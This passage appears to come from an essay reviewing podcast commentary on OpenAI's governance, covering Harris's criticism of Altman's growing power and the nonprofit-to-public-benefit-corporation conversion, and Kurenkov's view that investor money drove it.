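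Harris also thought that, in the years since OpenAI made its early commitments, Altman had kept gaining power with fewer checks on it, while well-qualified researchers kept resigning in protest. He said he had spoken to many current and former OpenAI researchers, and that those who left often thought the company was heading in the wrong direction or not using their skills properly. He said he was trying to be open about his biases. A little later he objected that OpenAI had raised money as a nonprofit and now wanted to be free of the obligations that came with it. He had no objection to public benefit corporations as such, since Anthropic and Musk's xAI were also organised that way.

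Kurenkov was less critical. He thought the explanation was "pretty straightforward": OpenAI needed money, and investors would not provide enough of it while a nonprofit with no duty to them was in charge. A detail from Harris himself supports this. Investors in the latest funding round could ask for their money back with 9 percent interest, about $7.2 billion in all, if OpenAI did not convert within two years. This commercial pressure was more ordinary than the job offers of 2023, and this time it was written into a contract.

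Harris's word "gutting" is too strong for the structure OpenAI adopted nine months later, because the foundation kept its power over the company's board. His prediction in #146, that nobody should expect the directors to vote Altman out again, has been more accurate. Altman returned to the board in March 2024 and was still running the company when he testified in May 2026.
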